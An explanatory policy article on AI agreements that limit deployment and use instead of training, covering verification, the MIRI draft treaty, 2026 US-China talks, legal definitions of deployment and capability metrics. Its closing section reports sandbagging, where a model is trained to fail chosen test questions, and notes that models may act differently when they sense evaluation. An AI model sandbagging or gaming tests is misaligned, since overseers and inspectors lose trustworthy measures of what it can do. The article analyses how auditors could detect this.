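# AI agreements that restrict deployment and use rather than training

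## What an AI agreement can restrict and how compliance is checked

States can try to control artificial intelligence (AI) by agreeing to restrict how models are made, chiefly by capping the computing power used to train them, or how finished models are deployed and used. A *deployment agreement* mainly restricts deployment and use, and it permits training or checks it only lightly. It might forbid particular uses, such as cyberattacks on power grids, or set a *capability ceiling*, a limit on how capable a deployed model may be. It might also limit *military integration*, the building of AI into weapons, targeting, or command and control.

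Supporters think these are the agreements that rival powers could actually sign. Critics object that they regulate the wrong stage, because a state that is free to train any model can keep a dangerous one in reserve. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model is made and what an outsider could observe at each stage.

### From chips to use

Checking compliance begins with specialised processors. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in the *Summary* of its draft treaty. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Because so few firms make this hardware, a treaty could register new chips at the factory, control their sale, or require owners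 to gather them in known places.

*Training* is the computation that produces a model or changes what it can do. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers, or weights, that determine the model's behaviour. This computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A treaty could cap the FLOP in a single run, require notice or approval of large runs, or forbid research that makes training more efficient. After the initial training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material to give it particular skills or habits. Fine-tuning can take far less computation than the initial run, so a rule against it is harder to police.

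*Inference* is running a finished model to produce outputs. At this stage, a treaty could confine the most capable models to registered data centres, limit the computing power that serves them, or require operators to keep records. *Deployment*, the last stage, is using a model for a purpose other than building or testing that model, whether for outside users or within the developer or the state. Bans on particular uses, capability ceilings and limits on military integration apply here, though the boundary between development and deployment is open to dispute.

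Two features of the technology make such rules hard to draft. First, the same chips can do both training and inference, so inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips what their owner is using them for. Second, a trained model is a file, so inspectors cannot be sure that a state has deleted its last copy of the weights, whereas they can watch a missile being cut up. Negotiators of a treaty that permits training therefore have to assume that any model the training produced may still exist.

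### Verification and the standard it has to meet

*Verification* is how one party checks whether another is complying. During the Cold War, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos, exchanged data, and eventually sent inspectors to the other's bases. Proposals for AI combine supply-chain records, monitoring of electricity use, espionage, whistleblowers and visits to data centres.

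*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes a problem that affects every such method. Inspection has to reveal enough about a state's arsenal to show that the state is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. The problem looks severe for data centres. To confirm that a cluster of chips is not training a forbidden model, an inspector may want to see code, data and the layout of the machines, which a competitor could steal or a saboteur could use to plan an attack.

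No inspection regime catches every violation, so arms controllers ask whether it catches enough. American officials defending the nuclear treaties of the 1970s promised "adequate" verification, while the Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". The usual statement of the standard, under either name, comes from Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze, who was defending the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate. He asked whether the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

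The test comes down to a comparison of times. Let $t_d$ be the time from the start of a violation to its detection, $t_r$ the time the other parties then need to respond, and $t_b$ the time from the start of the violation until it pays off. Verification is adequate if

$$t_d + t_r < t_b.$$

Whether monitoring is adequate depends on how quickly a violation of the rule could succeed. A few hidden missiles do not upset the balance between two large arsenals, and a force big enough to matter takes years to build, so $t_b$ is long and infrequent inspections are enough. The worrying case is *breakout*, a rapid move from permitted or hidden preparation to open violation, meant to succeed before others can respond. If a state already held a model that could do the prohibited work in a week, inspections every three months would be nearly useless, however thorough.

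### A treaty centred on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, is the most detailed proposal for limiting training. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement's first article bans both developing and deploying superintelligence, but almost all of its mechanisms apply to chips, training and research.

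Under the draft, training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and those above $10^{24}$ FLOP are illegal. A separate threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, must move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has roughly that much hardware.

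If an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for training, sixteen of them would reach the monitored threshold in about 18 days and the prohibited one in almost five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster of legal size could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks, but could hardly train a forbidden model in secret without far more hardware.

If a training run needs approval, the developer reports its code, data and estimated FLOP to a Coalition Technical Body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it on site. The body's staff can examine the data at the secure facility, ask to test the model at checkpoints, and pause the run if the results alarm them. If a facility's use of its chips cannot be verified, it must shut down. Member states can also demand short-notice inspections of places they suspect, and the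 draft recognises a right, as a last resort, to launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both were near the frontier in 2025, and the treaty's thresholds would make it illegal to train either again. The limits are low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. For the second reason, the draft also restricts research, which is harder to inspect than hardware.

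The MIRI treaty would still allow existing models to run, and monitoring under it starts by establishing whether chips are running those models or training new ones. Inspectors under a deployment agreement could pay less attention to training, but they would have to find out what models were being used for.

### Why negotiators turn to use, and the argument that they can

States give up much less by promising to restrict how they use AI than by agreeing to limit training. They don't have to admit a rival's inspectors to guarded data centres or stop training the models that civilian industry wants. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty starts with such a promise, in which the United States and China would jointly pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would negotiate verifiable training limits only after further steps, such as secure communication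 channels and advance notice of major training runs. Supporters of deployment agreements think states might reasonably stop near the initial pledge.

The obvious objection is that a state could sign, train a far stronger model in secret, and wait. The best answer available to supporters is an argument that the secret model would do that state no good. It has five premises:

1. A secret model gives no decisive advantage until its owner deploys it. (A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough that others could no longer resist or punish the state that holds it.)
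2. Other states can detect deployment.
3. They detect it in time to act.
4. Their response is credible and costly to the violator.
5. If using the model does not pay, developing it in secret does not pay either.

The requirements of detection, timeliness and response apply Nitze's standard to use instead of possession. Premise 1 allows $t_b$ to be measured from deployment. If a model can shift the balance of power while it is still officially under development, $t_b$ starts at some point during training, and a regime that checks only for deployment starts checking too late.

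Premise 5 reasons backwards from use to development. Say that a state with a hidden model gains $B$ if it deploys the model and gets away with it, loses $S$ if others detect the deployment and respond in time, and faces a probability $p$ that they will. Deployment is a losing bet when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + S}.$$

If that holds, the model sits idle and the state has wasted its money. When the prize $B$ equals the penalty $S$, a better than even chance of a timely response is enough to deter the state. If the prize is ten times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent. For a decisive advantage, it would have to be close to 100 per cent, because a state that has such an advantage can no longer be punished. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 1 and on the speed of detection. It also assumes that an idle model is worth nothing to its owner, but a state might want one as a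 hedge, kept ready in case the agreement collapses or a rival cheats.

Scher and colleagues do not accept the conclusion. They assume all parties will want assurance that nobody is running a secret project, and they fear a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. This loop could run entirely inside one developer, with no outside users to notice it.

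### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

The current talks between Washington and Beijing include nothing as demanding as either kind of agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reported both, along with a next round of talks in November. The White House fact sheet announced the same things under the name "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

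*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no verification or enforcement. Some in Washington don't want them to become arms control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Outside government, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had argued in July for a modest exchange of technical practice, with export controls excluded from negotiation.

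Chinese hopes for the November talks were somewhat more concrete. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account tied to the state broadcaster, drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and named the grading of AI risks and rules for reporting incidents as priorities. It wanted the rules to cover which events a country must report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to. Such rules would create a real obligation to report incidents, but they would not limit what either side builds or deploys. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks in Shenzhen to cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

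The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond their countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions and is the nearest thing yet to a bilateral limit on military integration. It is also very loose, since Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of launching a "major military operation", which is a much narrower promise. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call for AI always to remain under human control but no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed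 out that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue itself held its November round. Neither the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne nor Xinhua's account mentions a session. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article on what the talks should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month.

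Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead in the race for better models. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Washington is, in effect, trying unilaterally to hold back Chinese model training while it negotiates with Beijing only about use.

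## Where development ends and deployment begins

A pledge about the use of AI binds a state only once use begins, so its drafters have to define when that is. Arms control already has terms for each stage of a weapon's life, and they apply to AI models, though imperfectly.

| Term | For a missile | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Designing and building it | Training it, with the research and data preparation behind the training |
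| Testing | Firing it on a range to learn how it performs | Running it to learn what it can do and how it behaves |
| Possession | Holding it, in a depot or anywhere else | Holding a copy of the weights |
| Stationing | Placing it in a particular territory, or in orbit | Loading the weights onto hardware in a particular place, such as a warship |
| Deployment | Putting it into service with a force that can launch it | Putting the model to work for a purpose other than building or testing it |
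| Use | Launching it at a target | A particular act that the model performs or assists, such as breaking into a power grid |

Drafters need to distinguish deployment from use. The distinction is clear for a missile, which may stand ready in its silo for thirty years without being launched. With AI models, people tend to treat the two words as synonyms, because a model in service is in use all day. A capability ceiling restricts deployment, because it determines which models may be in service. A ban on cyberattacks against power grids restricts use, because it forbids the attack regardless of which model carries it out or how the owner describes the activity.

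*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, divides the possible subjects of a treaty on advanced AI agents into their development, capabilities and usage. Capabilities are hard to assign to either development or deployment, because a limit on them could apply from the day training ends or only from the day the model enters service. Under a deployment agreement, the limit applies from the later date.

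### A missile and a file

New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, counted an intercontinental missile as deployed if it was in or on a deployed launcher. The rule worked because a missile is in one place at a time. Moving a spare missile from a depot to a silo takes heavy vehicles and a crane, which satellites can see, and test-firing a missile uses it up.

A model's file is far easier to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on one drive and transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour. Copies of the file can sit in an archive, on a test server and in a military headquarters at once.

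Testing blurs the line between development and deployment, because developers find out what a model can do mainly by running it, and running it on a test question involves the same computation as running it on a real one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, translates possible treaty rules into things an inspector could measure. Further development of a model shows up as a new model and further deployment as new output, but a test produces new output too. If evaluators ask a model to find flaws in widely used software, they get a list of flaws that their government can later exploit.

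Moving a model from testing to full service requires no manufacturing. A state has to build every missile it fields, but it can run a thousand copies of a model from one file if it has enough chips. A state that has just finished a large training run has plenty of chips free.

Scale is good evidence of deployment, but a treaty that defined deployment by scale could miss dangerous uses. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, far more than most tests need, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. That leaves purpose, the criterion in the table above. Negotiators can write it into a treaty in a sentence, but an outsider watching a data centre can't observe it directly.

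### How European and Chinese law draws the line

The European Union has made the most detailed attempt to fix the boundary in law. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* attaches duties to placing AI systems or general-purpose models on the market, putting systems into service, and using them. *Article 3* defines placing on the market as making a system or model available in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, to someone else or "for own use". A "deployer" is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except private individuals using one for personal purposes.

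The Act does not cover research, testing and development before those events, systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, a preamble paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the military exemption on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence. The EU has thus left military AI to international law, which does not yet include a treaty restricting its use.

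*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, substantially amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the regulation delays enforcement of key obligations, eases requirements for certain businesses and adds prohibited practices. It did not change the provisions that set these boundaries, which are the exemptions for military systems, scientific research and pre-market work, and the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service.

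The Act also applies during training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP in training, or once it becomes known that the model will. The Commission has been able to enforce this and the other duties on such models since 2 August 2026. But the FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that never intends to release its model could at least argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

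Lawyers have not settled whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments. The case for coverage is that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and Recital 97 of the preamble treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies get the most from a model by giving it tools and permissions, which means building it into a system, so most serious internal use would qualify. The case against is that the Act's scope article mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market, and Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

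The exemption for scientific research raises another difficulty, because AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research. Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can fill a whole plant. By analogy, building a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be science, but the Act would apply to using a model to improve the training of the company's next product, because that is product research. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since the particle collider at CERN is pure science on an enormous scale, and a general discovery about learning may end up in the next commercial model.

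China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, draw a simpler line. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, quotes Article 2, which covers services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". The firm concludes that research and internal applications fall outside the rules. As far as these rules go, a Chinese laboratory may train any model and use it internally.

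Regulators were still applying the Measures in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 72 new services that completed registration in March and April. China's newer rules on AI that imitates human personality, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are likewise limited to services for the public in China, as the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) shows. A general AI law might change the boundary. The July 2026 issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists a call from China's planning commission to speed up work on such a law.

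The European and Chinese rules are meant to protect the public from products and services, so it makes some sense that they exempt armies and laboratories. Rival states negotiating a treaty would have nearly the opposite priorities. If they copied either definition word for word, the treaty would cover chatbots but not targeting systems.

California's Senate Bill 53 has more useful wording for internal use. The law, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. It then regulates internal use separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP must assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally and send the state a summary, by default every three months. Treaty drafters could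 do the same and avoid arguing over whether internal use counts as deployment. They would have to go further on government activity, though, because the California law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Hard cases

A model can be deployed even if only its developer's own staff use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes. Probing such a model for faults is testing, but using it to write code for the next model or draft the company's contracts is deployment. A definition that required outside users would exempt automated AI research, the internal use that worries critics most.

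The developer might reply that the next model is only a further-trained version of the same one, so the work still counts as development. A treaty therefore needs a rule for when a model becomes a new model. The European Commission has such a rule for a different purpose. A firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Under that threshold, a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP could receive about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of further training, roughly eight times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, and still count as the same model. A safer rule would count a model's output as part of its development only when the output is used directly to update that model's weights, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Using a model to write code for a training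 run would then count as deployment.

Safety evaluations with live internet access are harder to classify. They test the model, and a capability ceiling has to allow tests, or nobody could find out whether a model exceeds it without breaking the agreement. Yet a model on the open internet can write to strangers, rent servers and break into other people's machines. The EU AI Act deals with this by excluding "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption for pre-market work. Such a test counts as market release or entry into service unless the tester meets further conditions.

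A treaty could do much the same. The evaluation would still count as a test if it were temporary and the developer gave notice and kept full records, but bans on particular uses would still apply. If the model attacked a real power grid during the evaluation, the state that ran the evaluation would have broken a ban on such attacks, whatever it was trying to learn.

An army might also describe a military exercise as a test, such as one in which a model proposes targets to officers for two weeks against a simulated enemy. The exercise does test the model, but it also trains the officers and fits command procedures around the model's advice, so it should count as deployment, specifically as military integration. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers comparable activity by forbidding "any military preparations to use" such weapons. By contrast, a treaty that forbade only AI-selected strikes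 in war would not cover the exercise, because it involves no real strikes. A trial by a technical unit, with no operational staff or networks involved, could still count as a test.

Publishing a model's weights fits the definition of deployment awkwardly, because the publisher may never use the model. But others will, and the publisher can't recall the file. The European Commission counts a download as placing a model on the market, and AGORA's text of the California law includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying" in its definition of deployment. A treaty should treat publication as deployment too. Otherwise a state could publish a model above the ceiling and let its own army download it. The usual exception for sharing a model with outside evaluators can't cover publication, because a publisher can't limit the public to evaluation.

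A model that its owner stores after training and never runs again has not been deployed. Counting storage as deployment would turn a deployment agreement into a ban on possession, which inspectors could hardly check. California's lawmakers still listed storage, along with development, use and deployment, as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and they require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that special hardware might one day keep a frontier model contained, for instance by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could run them. Until such hardware exists, an owner can put a stored model into service about as fast as they can load it.

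An operator may give an old model new tools or more computing time for each problem. A cap on training doesn't apply because no training has taken place, even if the model can now do work it couldn't do a year earlier. A deployment agreement can handle this better if its ceiling applies to the whole running system and not only to the weights. An upgrade that could lift the system above the ceiling then counts as a new deployment, and the operator should have to test again.

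The EU AI Act has a similar concept called "substantial modification", an unforeseen change after release that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retesting after every such change could be a heavy burden, because developers constantly add tools and can't test every combination. A treaty might instead list the changes that require a new test, such as access to financial accounts or a tenfold increase in computing time.

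### Permitting training and checking it weakly

The verdict on the stored model assumes that training it was lawful. Deployment agreements can differ on this, and the phrase "restricting use rather than training" is often used for two different kinds. A permissive agreement would let its parties train any model, even in secret. A weakly checked limit would cap training runs, or at least require states to declare large ones, but would rely on satellites, spies and the occasional whistleblower to detect violations. The two would look much alike day to day because neither would send inspectors into data centres.

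The difference appears when a secret training run comes to light. Suppose an engineer defects with proof that a state has trained a model ten times larger than any it has acknowledged. Under the permissive agreement, the state has broken no promise and can truthfully say so. Its rivals can protest, tighten export controls or withdraw if the treaty lets them, but they could have done those things anyway.

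Under a weakly checked limit, the same evidence proves a violation. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, meaning it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other side to suspend or terminate the treaty. The rules are more complicated for treaties with more parties. The general law of state responsibility also allows injured states to take proportionate countermeasures that don't involve force, such as withholding something they would otherwise owe the violator.

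A legal limit on training may also make forbidden runs more likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the methods closest to being ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Such programmes need a rule whose violation people can report. If a training run is permitted, an engineer who exposes it is leaking a lawful state secret rather than reporting a breach.

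The history of biological weapons shows that a rule without inspectors can achieve something, though perhaps only a little. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme anyway. After the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described the programme, Britain and the United States could confront Moscow over the breach. In 1992 Russia acknowledged the programme and agreed to let them visit some biological sites. The visits petered out within a few years, and nobody was seriously punished. But if the only relevant treaty had been the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids using such weapons in war, the secret programme would have broken no rule.

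Even a very light limit on training can have this effect. If states had to declare every training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, they could still train whatever they wanted, but a secret run of that size would be a breach. The EU already asks something similar of companies that plan to release their models there. States would have to extend the duty to runs at military laboratories and runs for models that nobody intends to release, which are the ones they would least like to declare.

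## Banned services and ceilings on capability in service

Negotiators who want to limit deployment but not training can ban AI from performing specific services, or they can prohibit the deployment of any model above a set level of capability. A ban on services requires a list and a way to tell when a state has violated it. To set a ceiling, negotiators need a numerical measure of capability, and each of the leading candidates is flawed in some way that would matter to a treaty.

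### A ban on named services

An article banning services might read:

> 1. No Party shall use AI, or let anyone under its jurisdiction use or supply AI, (a) to help make or release a biological weapon, or (b) to break into or disrupt another state's power, water, health or payment systems without the operator's consent.
> 2. Each Party shall declare every model in service that could do these things with its safeguards removed. It shall describe the safeguards and name the organisations exempt from them.
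> 3. A Joint Commission shall decide whether a reported act breaks paragraph 1.
> 4. The Parties remain free to store any model, to train it, and to test it in ways that do not break paragraph 1.

The clause on cyberattacks is narrow on purpose. It leaves out spying on foreign ministries, which no major power is likely to give up.

To make the declaration in paragraph 2, a government has to find out which of its models could help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one test. Novices carry out simulated versions of the key steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare the success rates. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 25 per cent succeed with it, the model has added 15 percentage points to the success rate.

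This test is better suited to assessing the risk from terrorists than the risk from states. A government weapons programme employs trained virologists, and a model could help them greatly even if it adds little for novices. The result also depends on what the unaided group may use. If its members can consult last year's chatbots, a new model that is only slightly better will look harmless, even when the whole series of models has added a lot.

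A test of ability is even less useful for cyberattacks, because a defender looking for flaws in a hospital's software does the same work as an attacker. They differ in whose system they are examining and whether its operator agreed. The Joint Commission would therefore judge particular acts after they happened, using logs and the victim's evidence. It would also need some way to connect an intrusion to an AI service and the service to a state.

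Anything not on the list stays legal, including a model that was built to attack power grids but has never attacked one. Signatories therefore give up little by signing, but the treaty covers only the harms its drafters thought of. For example, using a model to speed up AI research is neither a biological attack nor a cyberattack, so it would be legal unless someone added it to paragraph 1.

### A ceiling on models in service

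A capability ceiling doesn't require drafters to foresee every harm. An article setting one might read:

An agreement could prohibit each party from putting into service, or letting anyone under its jurisdiction put into service, an AI system that scores above a ceiling, *C*, on an agreed measure. Service would include internal use and publication of the weights. Before a system entered service, its operator would declare the model, its tools and the most computing time it may spend on one task. A joint testing body would score the system under those conditions, with its safeguards off, and decide whether it may enter service. The parties would review *C* every six months and would remain free to train, store and test systems that score above it.

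A capability ceiling is applied before deployment, based on a system's score rather than a finding about somebody's conduct. The ceiling alone allows a system scoring below *C* to do anything, including attack a power grid, so a treaty might well contain both a ceiling and a ban on particular services.

The regular review addresses a problem that lawyers have already found with limits on training. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold of training computation as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it, because computation is only a rough guide to risk. Negotiators could treat *C* the same way, giving a system that scored slightly above it a fuller examination before anyone decided whether to bar it. The drawback is that the decision would then depend on judgment, and the Testing Body's Chinese and American members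 would have to agree on what the examination had found.

### Test scores and task lengths

Exams, the obvious measure of capability, stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the highest legitimate score is around 93 per cent. Negotiators could therefore have learned almost nothing about the next models from a ceiling of 92 per cent on MMLU.

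Composite indices last longer because their maintainers can add harder tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index that scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 at 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the ceiling *C* were 155, Gemini 3 Pro would be under it by the best estimate, but a rival could cite the range to insist that it was over. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, so even a six-month review may be too slow.

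Another approach is to measure how long a task a model can complete. The evaluation group METR gives models tasks that human professionals have been timed on and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the usual curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. A ceiling of eight hours would then mean that no model in service could do a typical day's work more often than not.

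A ceiling stated in hours is easier to explain to a parliament than one stated in index points. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's longer tasks also need more specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving, so the horizon mixes several abilities. A model could have a short horizon in programming and still be dangerously good at virology. Long horizons are also expensive to measure, because evaluators have to pay professionals to spend weeks on the same tasks.

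### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a ceiling on capability is a minimum perplexity. Researchers usually report the model's *loss*, or log-perplexity, instead, which is the expression inside the brackets.

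The measure is attractive because it stays useful for longer than an exam does, and because developers compute it anyway. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Perplexity, though, is measured after pretraining, so it misses the capability a model gains when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published for three OpenAI models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have kept GPT-4.5 out of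 service while allowing the more capable o3.

The gap can grow over years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, despite being almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that with perplexity held constant, the scores of open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast (35 to 75 per cent) as the frontier of such models. Ivanov is unsure how well this applies to closed models, particularly if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into later training.

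Loss is also hard to compare between laboratories because it is an average per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If one developer's software split the same text into 30 per cent more tokens, a loss of 0.90 would fall to 0.69 without the model predicting the whole text any better. Testers can fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and giving every laboratory the same unpublished text.

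Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would rank as the weakest model in the world. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and some changes would be hard to classify as cheating or legitimate. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, but its score would then no longer be comparable with other developers' scores.

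Perplexity has another drawback for a deployment agreement. The Joint Testing Body couldn't get the figure by testing the finished product, because reinforcement learning changes how the model predicts ordinary text. It would need a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and probably the training data and code to check for tricks. The treaty would then require inspecting development, which it was meant to avoid.

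### Scores that move

On any measure, a model's performance depends on the tools, prompts, supporting software and computing time it is given. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives a higher and a lower forecast of how agents will perform on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. The higher forecast assumes that developers have optimised the agent's tools, prompts and scaffold, the software that lets a model work through many steps. The lower one assumes no such effort and no extra computing time at inference. A treaty could adopt either set of conditions for its official tests, and the choice might determine whether a given model passes.

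One way to use extra computing time is to repeat an attempt. A model that breaks into a test system once in ten attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, so the 65 per cent figure is the relevant one for attacks. Paragraph 2 of the ceiling article therefore requires the operator to declare tools and computing time. But an operator can change both in an afternoon, and the rule that a large upgrade requires a new test works only if somebody notices the upgrade.

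Developers now tune their models to score as high as possible, but a ceiling would also give them a reason to score just below *C*. They could train a model to fail selected questions, a practice called sandbagging. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers this likely to be detectable. Auditors could fine-tune the model on the tested tasks to bring out suppressed ability, and use automated reviewers to search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. These checks require far more access than an ordinary exam, including access to the weights. Models may also behave differently in tests without being told to. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he expects future models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated.

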